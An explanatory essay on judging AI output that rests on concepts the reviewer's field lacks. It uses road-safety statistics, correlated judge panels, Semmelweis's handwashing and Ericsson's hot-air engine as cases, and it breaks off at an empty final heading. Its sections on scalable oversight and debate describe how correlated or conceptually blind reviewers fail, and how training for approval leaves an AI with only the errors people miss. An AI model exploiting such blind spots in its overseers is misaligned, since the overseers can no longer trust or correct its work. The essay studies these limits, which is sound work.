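# Supervising AI work that rests on concepts the supervisor's field does not yet have

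## What it is to lack a concept, and why careful reviewers miss it

A supervisor, or reviewer, is the person or group who decides whether to accept an AI system's output, reward it or act on it. Most research on supervision deals with reviewers who have too little time, knowledge or skill for the task. A different problem arises when judging the work correctly requires an idea that nobody in the reviewer's field has formed. Experts have faced this problem before. Physicians judged the causes of a hospital fever before they had the idea of germs, and mathematicians judged a theorem about infinite sums before they had the idea of uniform convergence. Supervisors of advanced AI may now face it too, because an AI system can produce work that rests on ideas no person has yet.

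Suppose a road authority reviews its safety spending in a country where nobody has described regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results that are partly due to chance to be followed by more ordinary ones. An engineer picks the twenty junctions that had the most accidents last year, 240 in total, and puts up warning signs. The next year the same junctions have 160 accidents. A careful reviewer recounts the police reports, checks that traffic did not fall, asks about the weather, and approves signs for the whole country. But the signs had no effect. Some of the twenty junctions were dangerous, while others had just had an unlucky year, and the bad luck did not repeat. A junior colleague had predicted in a memo that accidents at the worst junctions would fall even without signs, but the reviewer rejected it because the colleague had named nothing that would make them fall.

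### What counts as a missing concept

The reviewer lacked a distinction between how dangerous a junction is and how unlucky it was in one year. In general, a missing concept is a distinction that a reviewer needs to judge an output correctly but that nobody in the reviewer's field has drawn yet.

Lacking a concept differs from lacking a fact or a skill. If a bypass had opened in March and the reviewer had not heard of it, she could have found out with one phone call. If she had known about regression to the mean but bungled the arithmetic, a statistician could have corrected it. Because she lacked the concept, she did not know whom to call or what to ask. The police reports she had recounted also contained the figures that would have exposed her mistake, the accident counts at bad junctions that got no signs, but she had no reason to look at them.

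*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) uses a familiar finding from child psychology that separates facts from concepts. Young children who watch someone pour the same quantity of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one still believe that the tall glass holds more. They have seen the relevant fact but lack the adult's concept of volume.

The definition is harder to apply when the concept exists somewhere else, as it did for those children, whom any adult in the room could have helped. *Unknown Unknowns*, a short popular article from the University of Michigan, describes how the merchant Frederic Tudor shipped Massachusetts river ice to Martinique in 1806. Refrigeration was a common idea in Massachusetts, but the islanders had no notion of it and had never had a cold drink, so the cargo melted unsold. The road reviewer, similarly, might have an insurance actuary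 down the corridor who has allowed for regression to the mean for years. Until they talk, her judgment is as wrong as if nobody had the idea, so her field does lack the concept. But in this case she can find the concept and borrow it. If no field has it, somebody has to invent it first, and a reviewer cannot tell from within her own field which situation she is in.

*Hypocognition* (Wu and Dunning, 2018) reviews research on expertise and cultural differences, and uses its title term for lacking the mental or linguistic representation of a concept. It concludes that people "cannot be expected to identify when they are in a hypocognitive state". Part of the reason is that nothing feels missing to them. *Hypocognition: Beyond Comprehension*, a University of Cambridge summary of the article, highlights the related idea of hypercognition, in which people apply concepts they do have to cases where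 those concepts don't belong. The road reviewer did this with the concept of a cause. Accidents fell after the signs went up, and the reviewer accepted that the signs had worked without questioning it.

This is also why care offers so little protection. A careful reviewer makes thorough use of the checks her field has. This reviewer's checks on the counts, the traffic and the weather were all worth making, but none found a problem, and each one made her more confident in the wrong answer.

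### Rejected, accepted, or in unfamiliar terms

The reviewer made a false rejection when she turned down the memo, which was sound, and a false acceptance when she approved the signs, which were unsound. The same conceptual gap caused both errors. A false rejection leaves people without something useful, though the idea may come back later with better evidence. With a false acceptance, people act on the mistake, and in this case they spend a national budget on it.

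In other cases, the output itself uses terms that are new to the reviewer. Suppose an AI system advises against the signs because most of the twenty junctions have a high "fade score", a quantity it derived itself from thirty years of records. The reviewer can at least see that she does not understand the term, but she cannot tell whether the fade score is a discovery or nonsense, so she could wrongly accept it or wrongly reject it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen in AI safety research. They write that as AI agents take over more of that work, its arguments could rely on concepts alien to people, and assessments of whether a new system is safe could drift towards structures that human readers do not recognise.

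Unfamiliar vocabulary can warn reviewers that they lack a concept, but a new concept may also come under a familiar word. Rane and colleagues point out that an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist would both talk about "motion", though the Aristotelian would mean changes of quality in general and the Newtonian would mean the mechanics of moving bodies. The shared word would hide the difference. If an AI system used an ordinary word in a new sense, its reviewers could likewise believe they had understood it when they had not.

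### Why more reviewers do not help

Appointing several judges, the usual remedy for one judge's fallibility, does not correct systematic error, meaning an error that careful judges share and make in the same direction. Ten reviewers trained at the same road authority would all read the fall from 240 accidents to 160 as a success. Extra judges help when they err independently, because one person's overestimate then tends to cancel another's underestimate.

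A short calculation shows how much a panel loses. Let each of n judges score an output, let each judge's error average out to zero over many outputs with variance v, and let the errors of any two judges have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they err in lockstep. The variance of the panel's average error is then v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. A panel of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

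m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten judges with r = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so m is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. The ten opinions together carry little more information than one. Adding judges barely helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.25. Two judges whose errors were unrelated would give m = 2, which is more than even a thousand of these judges could provide.

This result is an old one in the study of expert opinion. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) summarizes the formula as showing that one more correlated expert adds "usually very little".

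Correlations as high as 0.8 occur in practice. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023 and estimated a correlation of 0.80 to 0.84 between forecasters' errors about economic growth. For inflation it was 0.58 to 0.65. At the shortest horizon, averaging five growth forecasters reduced the mean squared error to 84% of a single forecaster's, and averaging fifteen reduced it only to about 82%. Gaba, in *Question the Consensus of Experts*, cites a lower average correlation of 0.6 between business managers' sales forecasts, which makes ten managers' forecasts worth about 1.6 independent ones.

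AI developers increasingly use AI models as judges, and these share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

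More accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each judged 91% to 93% of the test pairs correctly, far above the small open models in the same study. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with about 0.2 among the small models, and the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a group of six strong ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because strong and weak models made different mistakes. However, the three strongest models voting alone were right slightly more often than the mixed panel, so a more independent panel is not always more accurate.

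Even these figures are too optimistic for a missing concept. One reason is that the formula assumes each judge's errors average out to zero, but a gap in a field's ideas biases every judgment of a certain kind in the same direction. If all the judges share a fixed error b, the panel's mean squared error is b² + v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and adding judges does not reduce the b² term. The physicist E. T. Jaynes illustrated this with the Emperor of China, an example discussed in the LessWrong post *On the importance of systematic biases in science*. Nobody can learn the Emperor's height by polling millions of subjects who have never seen him, because they report shared folklore. In a calculation in a note to the post, a shared error of one third leaves a total error of 0.43 after a hundred observations and 0.334 after a million.

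The other reason is that measuring r requires knowing the right answers. Kohli used the human annotators for this, and Hossain and colleagues used a set of trusted labels. If the people who write the trusted labels lack the same concept as the judges, the judges' resulting mistakes count as correct. The measured correlation then covers only the field's other errors, and the panel looks more reliable than it is.

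### What an AI system learns from such judgments

Developers use reviewers' verdicts to train AI systems. People compare or score a system's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Scattered mistakes do limited harm. If reviewers pick the better of two answers 60% of the time and their errors are random, the data still favor better answers overall, and collecting more data makes that preference clearer. But if reviewers pick the worse answer on 90% of the questions that depend on a concept they lack, the data favor worse answers to those questions, and collecting more reinforces the error.

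An AI system that learned from the road authority would recommend signs at whichever junctions had just had an unusually bad year for accidents. Checking its advice against results would not expose the mistake, because accidents at those junctions really would fall. More generally, Bowkis and colleagues describe how a system trained on systematically flawed human judgment makes the corresponding mistakes, which later human review is unlikely to catch because the reviewers have the same flaw as the people who supplied the training signal. Training for approval also leaves the system with only the errors that people do not notice.

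*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists sources of systematic error in human ratings, including limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. A missing concept is another source of such error. It is harder to deal with than most because nobody has the idea yet, so nobody can warn raters about it as psychologists can about a known bias.

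### Scalable oversight and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. AISI describes the basic idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2022) reports an early experiment using tasks that specialists can do but that ordinary people and the AI models of the day could not. On two sets of test questions, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

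In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, usually a person, who decides which side is right. Training rewards the winner. In many versions the debaters narrow their dispute one step at a time, so that the judge rules only on a small final point. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline what a safety argument based on debate would need. One of their assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human answers to the questions that reach people must reward the truth reliably enough. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes noise in human answers, which a method can overcome by asking often enough, from systematic errors, despite which the method must stay safe.

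Experiments with debate give mixed results. Buhl and colleagues found evidence that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, but little evidence that it helps otherwise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used ten scientific and technological discoveries and accounted for judges' prior beliefs. People revised wrong judgments after a debate, but AI judges were erratic. In one condition, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain the drop. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work on four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method's rate fell as the gap in ability between the overseer and the stronger system it oversaw widened.

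Specialists already knew the answers in the 2022 experiment, and the 2026 debates were about discoveries already made. This design is sensible because experimenters need to be able to mark the judges right or wrong. But the results only cover cases where the judge lacks facts, skills or concepts that somebody else has, so they do not show what happens when nobody has the concept.

Debate might still help there. A debater who has the idea of regression to the mean could tell the road reviewer to look up the counts for the bad junctions that got no signs, and she could check them without having the idea herself. Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, because some of the small questions at the end of a debate will still call for judgment. If judging them takes the missing concept, the reviewer will make her error there instead.

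Two questions follow. First, can a reviewer notice a gap that has no name when the accepted explanation fits and the better one is an unconceived alternative (a hypothesis that fits equally well but that nobody has thought of)? Second, can people test a concept that an AI system has invented, such as the fade score, when the standard that would show its worth may depend on the concept itself? *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) calls this second difficulty the verifier gap.

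## Childbed fever in Vienna, judged without the idea of germs

In the 1840s, obstetricians at the Vienna General Hospital had good records of a problem they could not explain. Childbed fever, now known to be an infection, killed healthy women within days of giving birth, and killed far more in one of the hospital's two maternity clinics than in the other. A young assistant, Ignaz Semmelweis, found a way to bring the worse clinic's death rate down to the level of the other's. His chief, Johann Klein, and professors of obstetrics across Europe judged his work, and most of them rejected his explanation. Neither he nor they had the idea that later settled the matter, that a living thing can pass from one body to another and multiply there.

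### Two clinics in one hospital

The time of a woman's arrival decided which clinic she entered. Semmelweis describes the rule in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis Of Childbed Fever* (1861). The first clinic took all new patients from four o'clock on Monday afternoon until four on Tuesday, the second took them for the next 24 hours, and so on in turn, except that the first clinic took all of them from Friday to Sunday. It therefore admitted patients four days a week and the second three. A woman's age or the difficulty of her labour had little to do with the day she arrived, so the two groups should have been much alike. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, call the arrangement almost a randomised trial.

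At first, medical students and student midwives trained in both clinics, and the death rates were about the same. A decree of October 1840 sent all the medical students to the first clinic and all the student midwives to the second. Over the next six years, patients in the first clinic died at two and a half times the rate of those in the second. The true difference was larger, because in bad months the first clinic moved its sick patients to the general hospital, which recorded their deaths in its own figures.

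| Period | First clinic: deaths / births | Second clinic: deaths / births |
|---|---|---|
| 1834–39, students mixed | 1,041 / 16,440 (6.3%) | 668 / 10,669 (6.3%) |
| 1841–46, students separated | 1,989 / 20,042 (9.9%) | 691 / 17,791 (3.9%) |
| June–December 1847, chlorine wash in first clinic | 56 / 1,841 (3.04%) | 32 / 3,306 (0.97%, all of 1847) |
| 1848, chlorine wash in first clinic | 45 / 3,556 (1.27%) | 43 / 3,219 (1.33%) |

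The table omits 1840 because that year fits neither period. Most of it came before the decree, so it is unclear why the first clinic already lost 9.2% of its patients and the second only 2.7%.

One widely accepted explanation blamed "atmospheric-cosmic-telluric changes", vague influences that spread over whole districts. The philosopher Carl Hempel, in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), retells Semmelweis's objection that such influences could hardly affect one clinic for years and spare the other, or be widespread in the hospital while the city outside had almost no cases. Crowding could not explain the difference either, since the second clinic was more crowded. Some people suspected that male students, especially foreign ones, examined women too roughly. The hospital halved the number of students, and deaths dropped at once, but the improvement was gone within three months. A priest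 on his way to the dying used to ring a bell as he walked through the first clinic's wards, which might have frightened the patients. Semmelweis got him to stop, but nothing changed. He also had women give birth lying on their sides, only because the second clinic did it that way.

Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who visited Vienna in 1847, described more attempts to prevent the deaths in an article that Croft and Kadar (2020) translated. The hospital changed the bed linen often, whitewashed the walls and fumigated the rooms. It also had the two clinics exchange wards, but the deaths continued in the first clinic after it moved.

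These were sensible things to try, and most were proper tests. But each concerned the building, the air, the patients' fears or the students' manners, because those were the kinds of cause the doctors knew to consider. Other facts were known but suggested no cause to them. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital rarely fell ill. Almost all the women in the first clinic whose labour lasted more than a day died, but this was not so in the second.

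### From a pricked finger to a chlorine wash

In early 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, the professor of forensic medicine, died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. His body showed inflammation of the veins and lymph vessels and of the membranes around the lungs, heart, abdominal organs and brain. Semmelweis had seen the same damage in hundreds of dead mothers and in their newborn babies, and he concluded that Kolletschka had died of the same disease. This conclusion already required changing the concept of childbed fever, which physicians had regarded as a disease only of women who had just given birth, so that by definition a male professor could not have it.

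The knife had carried matter from a corpse into Kolletschka's blood. If the women had died of the same disease, Semmelweis reasoned, the same matter had probably reached them. Doctors and medical students came to the labour ward from the morgue and examined every woman there, while the midwives had much less to do with corpses. The doctors' and students' hands still smelled of the morgue after they washed with soap, which showed that the soap had not got them clean. This also made sense of the long labours, because a woman who spent a day or more in the labour room was examined many more times.

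From the middle of May 1847, Semmelweis made everyone in the first clinic wash in a chlorine solution before entering the labour room, and he later switched to cheaper chlorinated lime. He judged the solution by whether it removed the smell, and he knew nothing about the bacteria it also killed.

At first Semmelweis thought one chlorine wash at the door was enough, because students could not pick up more cadaveric matter inside. In October 1847 the clinic admitted a woman with a discharging cancer of the womb and gave her the bed where rounds began. The examiners washed with soap after touching her, then examined twelve women in labour, and eleven of them died. Semmelweis concluded that decaying matter from living patients could also cause the fever, and he required the chlorine wash between examinations too. In November most of the women in one room died after a patient with a festering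 knee joined them. He decided that heavily contaminated air could also carry the matter, and he isolated such patients from then on.

### What the numbers could show, and when

Semmelweis wrote that in the last seven months of 1847 the first clinic's death rate was below the second's. In his own tables it was higher, at 3.04% compared with 0.97% for the second clinic over the whole year. Slips like this lend some support to Tulodziecki's *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), which argues that he was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for.

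Another error weakened Semmelweis's case. His book lists 912 births in the first clinic for February 1847, when every other month that winter and spring had about 300. Lynøe and colleagues argue that the figure should be 312, which fits the death rate printed beside it. With 912 births in February, the clinic lost 120 of 2,134 women from January to May, or 5.6%. With 312, it lost 120 of 1,534, or 7.8%, which makes the later fall to 3.04% look much larger.

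Lynøe and colleagues are almost certainly right about the misprint. Wieger's article gives 3,375 births for 1847, which is exactly the sum of the corrected monthly figures. But his article appeared in 1849 and the book in 1861, so a correct total was in print twelve years before the wrong one. They also suggest that the miscalculation strengthened Klein's doubts at the time, but they have not shown that the same error was in papers Klein saw in the 1840s, as it would have to have been.

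Even with the right figures, the results of 1847 were weaker than they now look. The absolute difference between the clinics had shrunk, but the first clinic's death rate after chlorine washing began was still about three times the second's, much as before, because the second clinic had improved that year without chlorine. In 1848 the gap disappeared, and no women in the first clinic died of the fever in March or August.

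### The objections of Levy and Klein

Carl Levy, who ran the maternity hospital in Copenhagen, heard of the wash from a colleague in Kiel and published a critical review in 1848. He found Semmelweis's views too unclear and his observations too fleeting to support a scientific conclusion.

One of his two main arguments was that the small amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could not kill a patient. This is good reasoning for an ordinary poison, because the harm depends on the dose and washing with soap leaves only a trace. An anonymous editorial in the *Gazette médicale de Paris*, which Croft and Kadar also translate, similarly questioned how merely doing fewer autopsies could account for 32 deaths in one clinic against 600 in the other, when midwives handled some corpses too.

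A few germs can multiply into a lethal number, which explains how so little matter could cause childbed fever. Semmelweis could not give this explanation, but he did not need it to answer Levy. The knife that killed Kolletschka had carried no more matter than a fingernail does, and physicians had spent fifty years scratching tiny quantities of cowpox into people's arms and watching the effects spread through the body. Levy was right to ask how so little matter could do so much, but he was not justified in concluding that it couldn't.

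He also argued, as Klein did, that the fall in deaths was chance variation. This was a much better objection, at least in 1847, because childbed fever came in waves. Between March and September 1841, with no chlorine wash, the first clinic had lost only 51 of 1,612 women, or 3.2%, nearly the same as the 3.04% that Semmelweis reported for seven months with the wash. In the first three months of 1847, also before the wash, it lost 2.9%. In April it lost 57 of 312 women, or 18.3%, and the wash began in May. After such a month, regression to the mean alone could have brought an improvement, as it did at the road junctions.

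Semmelweis's friends made this worse. The dermatologist Ferdinand von Hebra announced the discovery in a Viennese medical journal in December 1847. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) reports that Hebra compared a death rate of 18% before the wash with 2.45% after it. The 18% came from April and May alone and left out the previous three months, when the rate was low.

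Semmelweis had an explanation for those months. The assistant then in charge had seldom gone to the morgue, and the students had followed his example. Semmelweis came back on 20 March and dissected corpses nearly every morning before examining the women in labour. He wrote that only God knew how many patients had died because of him. The explanation fits, but he offered it after the event, and a sceptic could reasonably have asked for a prediction.

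By the end of 1848, chance was no longer a good explanation for the fall in deaths at the first clinic. The clinic had gone a full year with a death rate of 1.27%, lower than in any year since 1822. More importantly, the second clinic next door had the same weather and patients who differed only in their day of arrival. Its death rate had been far lower for six years running, and the difference vanished in the first full year of washing. A reviewer could make this comparison without believing anything about decaying matter. It was a test in existing terms, meaning a check of a new idea by consequences that people can state and observe without using the idea. The statistical theory Klein needed to judge how far to trust the comparison did not exist yet, and the first deliberately randomised trial in medicine came a century later, but he had the numbers for both clinics and remained unconvinced.

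Semmelweis then tried to answer the objection with animal experiments. In 1849 he and a colleague put infected matter into nine rabbits that had just given birth, and seven of them showed changes like those in the dead women. The work ended early, and a second series in 1850, under the physiologist Ernst Brücke, gave ambiguous results. Brücke recommended continuing the trial in the clinic instead, but this was no longer possible because Klein had not renewed Semmelweis's appointment.

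### Why he met resistance, and whether the wash needed its theory

Historians still disagree about why doctors resisted Semmelweis's result. Zuzana Parusniková attributed the resistance mainly to his insistence on a single cause for every case, and partly to his inability to communicate. In their reply to her, Lynøe and colleagues accept that the single cause played some part, but they think other things mattered more. Hebra published too early, with results that the October cancer case had spoiled and a hypothesis that did not yet cover living patients. Senior professors used their authority against a junior colleague. Doctors who accepted the result also had to admit that they had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. As for communication, they say Semmelweis deliberately kept quiet for years because he expected people to accept the truth without being persuaded.

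The argument that publication was premature has a weak point. Lynøe and colleagues say that the much better results of 1848 did not appear until 1861, but Wieger printed them in April 1849. They did not persuade the Paris editorial writer, who replied that epidemics of childbed fever were unpredictable and that the fall in deaths might have had a quite separate cause. Kadar and Croft think the main objection in Europe, and Klein's too, was that the fall in deaths after handwashing began did not prove that handwashing had caused it. They also dispute that Semmelweis ever published a version of his theory limited to corpses.

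*What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) gives some support to Parusniková's explanation. Physicians of the time defined a disease by its symptoms or by the damage it did to the body, and they expected most diseases to have many causes. Semmelweis came to define childbed fever by its cause, as the fever that follows when the body absorbs decaying animal matter. To his colleagues this looked like a verbal trick, since any case with another cause no longer counted as childbed fever. Carl Braun, who took over his post in 1849, listed thirty possible causes, with infection from corpses at number 28.

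Yet Braun seems to have kept the wash. While Semmelweis ran it, 142 of 6,495 women died, or 2.19%. Jadraque and Carter calculate that only 66 fewer women would have died if that rate had continued under Braun until the end of 1853. A return to the 1846 death rate would have meant about 2,200 extra deaths. Lynøe and colleagues instead say that washing at the clinic became half-hearted after Semmelweis left, and that the death rate climbed to 9.1% in 1854. The two accounts cover different years, and the second clinic's rate also jumped in 1854, to 6.2%, so careless students in the first clinic can't fully explain the rise.

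Braun's approach is an example of black-box acceptance, which means acting on a result because it works, without accepting or understanding the explanation offered for it. Lynøe and colleagues believe that Semmelweis might have succeeded if he had asked only for this, presenting the chlorine wash and the fall in deaths and keeping his theory to himself. They point out that many doctors who rejected the theory adopted the wash anyway. They also mention the surgeon Joseph Lister, whose antiseptic spray was taken up quickly by surgeons. It treated the air above a wound, which suited the old belief in bad air and didn't blame anyone's hands. But the comparison is weak evidence, because Lister came some fifteen years later, after Louis Pasteur had proposed that microbes cause disease.

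Evidence from other cities is mixed. In January 1852 an American medical journal reported both the result and the theory with approval, in a notice entitled *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*. Sinclair writes in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909) that Amsterdam and Kiel adopted the method, and that Levy did too despite his objections. But Sinclair also quotes a letter, written about ten years after the discovery, in which Levy says his staff hardly ever used chlorine. In the same correspondence Levy complained that nobody had properly studied the nature and effects of cadaveric matter. Semmelweis replied, in Sinclair's translation: "We would rather know less, and preserve the health of our patients more."

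Leaving out the theory would probably have won over some people like Braun, who objected to the single cause but not to the washing. It would not have answered Klein's doubts, or those in the Paris editorial, about whether the wash had done anything. Answering them required better evidence, such as the comparison between the clinics in 1848.

The theory was also useful, even though it was wrong about the harmful matter. When eleven women died in October 1847, it gave Semmelweis a reason to look at what the examiners had just touched and to require washing between patients. Doctors who knew only that washing after autopsies saved lives would have had no particular reason to make that change, and might just as easily have decided that the wash had stopped working.

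### How germs became an accepted cause

Microbes themselves were not new. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek had described them in 1676, but for most of the next two centuries physicians regarded the ones they saw in diseased tissue as a product of the disease. What they lacked was the idea that the microbe came first. In Vienna in the 1860s Carl Mayrhofer identified micro-organisms as the cause of childbed fever, in work that Carter (1985), in *Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory*, discusses. The idea prevailed more widely after Pasteur's work and that of the German physician Robert Koch, who studied anthrax and drew up criteria for showing that a given microbe causes a given disease. Textbooks usually give four:

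1. The microbe is present in every case of the disease and absent from healthy animals.
2. An investigator can take it from a sick animal and grow it in a pure culture, apart from everything else.
3. The cultured microbe produces the disease in a healthy animal.
4. The investigator can recover the same microbe from that animal.

The first criterion checks that the microbe and the disease occur together, and the third shows which produces the other by introducing the microbe first. The second, pure culture, separates the bacteria from everything else in a sample. Semmelweis gave his rabbits raw matter from patients, which contained decayed tissue, fluids and bacteria, so even a perfect result would not have shown which of these did the harm. Pure culture also answers Levy, because each transfer to a fresh culture dilutes whatever came from the original animal. If material from the tenth culture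 still kills, the cause must be something that grows. The fourth criterion confirms that it grew in the new animal too.

Between 1878 and 1906, researchers used the criteria to identify about twenty microbes as causes of particular diseases. This success also encouraged some researchers, for a time, to look for a microbe that caused illnesses that in fact came from a lack of vitamins.

Another problem was that investigators found the bacteria of cholera and typhoid in healthy people, who could still infect others. The streptococcus responsible for many epidemics of childbed fever also often lives harmlessly in the throat. These carriers violate the first criterion, that the microbe be absent from the healthy, and complicate the third, since exposure does not always lead to illness. As Jadraque and Carter note of childbed fever, the microbe is necessary but not sufficient, and the outcome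 also depends on the strain and the patient's resistance. Koch's criteria rested on the assumption that a microbe which causes a disease will do so in whoever has it. Researchers had to distinguish infection from illness, a distinction missing from the first criterion. A reviewer who applied that criterion strictly would have rejected the streptococcus as a cause of childbed fever.

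## Engines that reused their heat, judged without the idea of entropy

While most of Semmelweis's reviewers rejected a sound idea, about sixty guests aboard a new ship in New York harbour in January 1853 accepted an unsound one. The Swedish-born engineer John Ericsson had given the ship an engine that ran on hot air, and he said it could use the same heat over and over again. Many engineers doubted this, but few could explain what was wrong with it. They needed the concept of entropy, which is roughly a measure of how much of a system's energy can no longer do work. A handful of physicists were still working it out, and it had no name until 1865. Nearly thirty years after the ship's trial, when physicists had long had the concept, a senior US Navy engineer recommended another impossible engine.

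### Heat as a fluid that nothing uses up

In the late eighteenth century many scientists thought heat was caloric, a fluid too thin to weigh, which flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. The theory explained ordinary facts well, such as why cold water mixed with hot water gains as much heat as the hot water loses.

Caloric also seemed to pass through a steam engine undiminished. *John Ericsson and the Age of Caloric* (Ferguson, 1961) describes a comparison published in the London *Mechanics' Magazine* in 1852. An experimenter runs steam into a bath of cold water and measures how much it warms. He then sends the same quantity of steam through a working engine before it reaches the bath. According to the magazine, the water warms by the same amount, so the engine has done its work without using up any heat. In fact, the engines of the time turned 2% to 5%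 of their heat into work. Engineers could hardly measure heat that precisely, and they attributed any shortfall to radiation.

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, built a theory of engines on this assumption in 1824, although his notes show he was not satisfied with it. He compared caloric to the water that drives a mill. The water turns the wheel by falling, and all of it flows out at the bottom. In his theory, caloric likewise falls from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, and the work depends on how much falls and on the difference in temperature.

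Carnot derived a limit from this. He considered an engine so free of waste that it could run backwards, using exactly the work it had produced to lift the caloric back to the boiler. If a better engine got more work from the same fall of caloric, part of that work could drive the reversible engine backwards and return all the caloric to the boiler, and the rest would be left over. The pair could run forever and produce work from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can get more work from the same fall than a reversible one, and the most work a given amount of heat can produce depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine uses steam or air.

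In Carnot's theory, caloric leaves an engine undiminished but at a lower temperature, and returning it to the higher temperature takes at least as much work as it produced on the way down. His reasoning therefore did not support the hope of reusing it. But it was easy to accept that heat lasts forever and overlook the drop in temperature, and an inventor who did so might well hope to capture the caloric and send it through the engine again instead of wasting it.

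### The hot-air ship

The *Ericsson* was a wooden paddle ship about 250 feet long. Her engine had four working cylinders, each 14 feet across, with a smaller supply cylinder above each one. The supply cylinder drew in cold air and compressed it to about eight pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The air then passed through the regenerator, a box packed with 150 sheets of iron wire mesh. The mesh was still hot from the previous stroke and warmed the air. In the working cylinder, a coal fire heated the air further, making it expand and push up the piston. The spent air went out through the mesh and left much of its heat there for the next charge of air.

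This part of the design was reasonable, and power stations now use heat exchangers on the same principle. Robert and James Stirling had put a similar device in their Scottish air engines. Daub (1974), in *The Regenerator Principle in the Stirling and Ericsson Hot Air Engines*, explains that the Stirlings called it an economizer because it prevented waste. Ericsson called it a regenerator because he imagined that the power of the heat came back. In a letter quoted in Scientific American's *Ericsson on the "Ericsson"* (1853), he said that the engine's heat came mainly from the regenerator, not the fire.

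Ericsson had observations that seemed to support this. A smaller test engine had often run for an hour after his men removed the fire. Ferguson points out that it was driving no load, and that the hot brickwork of the firebox held enough heat to keep it turning. Ericsson also reported that the ship burned almost as much coal at the dock, with the paddles turning about four and a half times a minute, as it did under way at nine. He took this to mean that the regenerator supplied more heat as the engine sped up. But Ferguson estimates that the engine turned only about a sixteenth of its heat into work. If the rest was wasted, even a large change in the work would barely have changed how much coal the ship burned.

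The trial took place on 11 January 1853. Ericsson explained the engine with a pasteboard model, and reporters rode up and down on the open tops of the pistons. After a two-and-a-half-hour trip, the guests passed resolutions declaring the invention's "now incontestable success" (reprinted in *Caloric Ship 'Ericsson'*, Grace's Guide). Ericsson had told them that such an engine would cost a fifth as much to run as a steam engine of the same power. The next day's *Tribune* announced that the age of steam was over. According to *The Big Engine That Couldn't*, in Invention & Technology, the Secretary of the Navy soon asked Congress for half a million dollars to have Ericsson build a hot-air frigate, but Congress refused.

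The ship had made about 6.5 knots, while Collins Line steamers crossed the Atlantic at 14. Ericsson put the engine's power at 600 horsepower. Other estimates at the time ranged from 116 to 316, and Ferguson calculated about 250. Doubling the speed would have taken roughly eight times the power. The ship was slower still on a voyage to Washington in February, and the fires burned and buckled the bottoms of the cylinders. Ericsson replaced the engine with a smaller one that ran at higher pressure, but a squall sank the ship during a trial in April 1854. The owners raised it and put in a steam engine.

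The ship's failure was weak evidence about whether heat can do its work twice. Air at such low pressure needs enormous cylinders, so the *Ericsson* would have been slow even if the regenerator had worked as well as its inventor hoped. The useful test was to measure how much work the engine did for each pound of coal. Thomas Ewbank, a former Commissioner of Patents, asked why people should quarrel for months about the weight of a piece of metal "when the scales are at your elbows". Engineers already had a friction brake for measuring an engine's output and could have fitted one to the smaller test engine, but Ericsson never let a competent outsider make the measurement.

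The test would probably have gone badly for him. He said that the ship burned six tons of coal a day, but Ferguson estimates from the size of the grates that it burned nearer twelve, about what a Collins steamer would burn at the same speed. At 250 horsepower, twelve tons a day is between four and four and a half pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. The best steam pumping engines in Cornwall needed about two and a half. Like the comparison of the two Vienna clinics, this test would have needed only concepts that people already had.

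### Good verdicts and bad arguments

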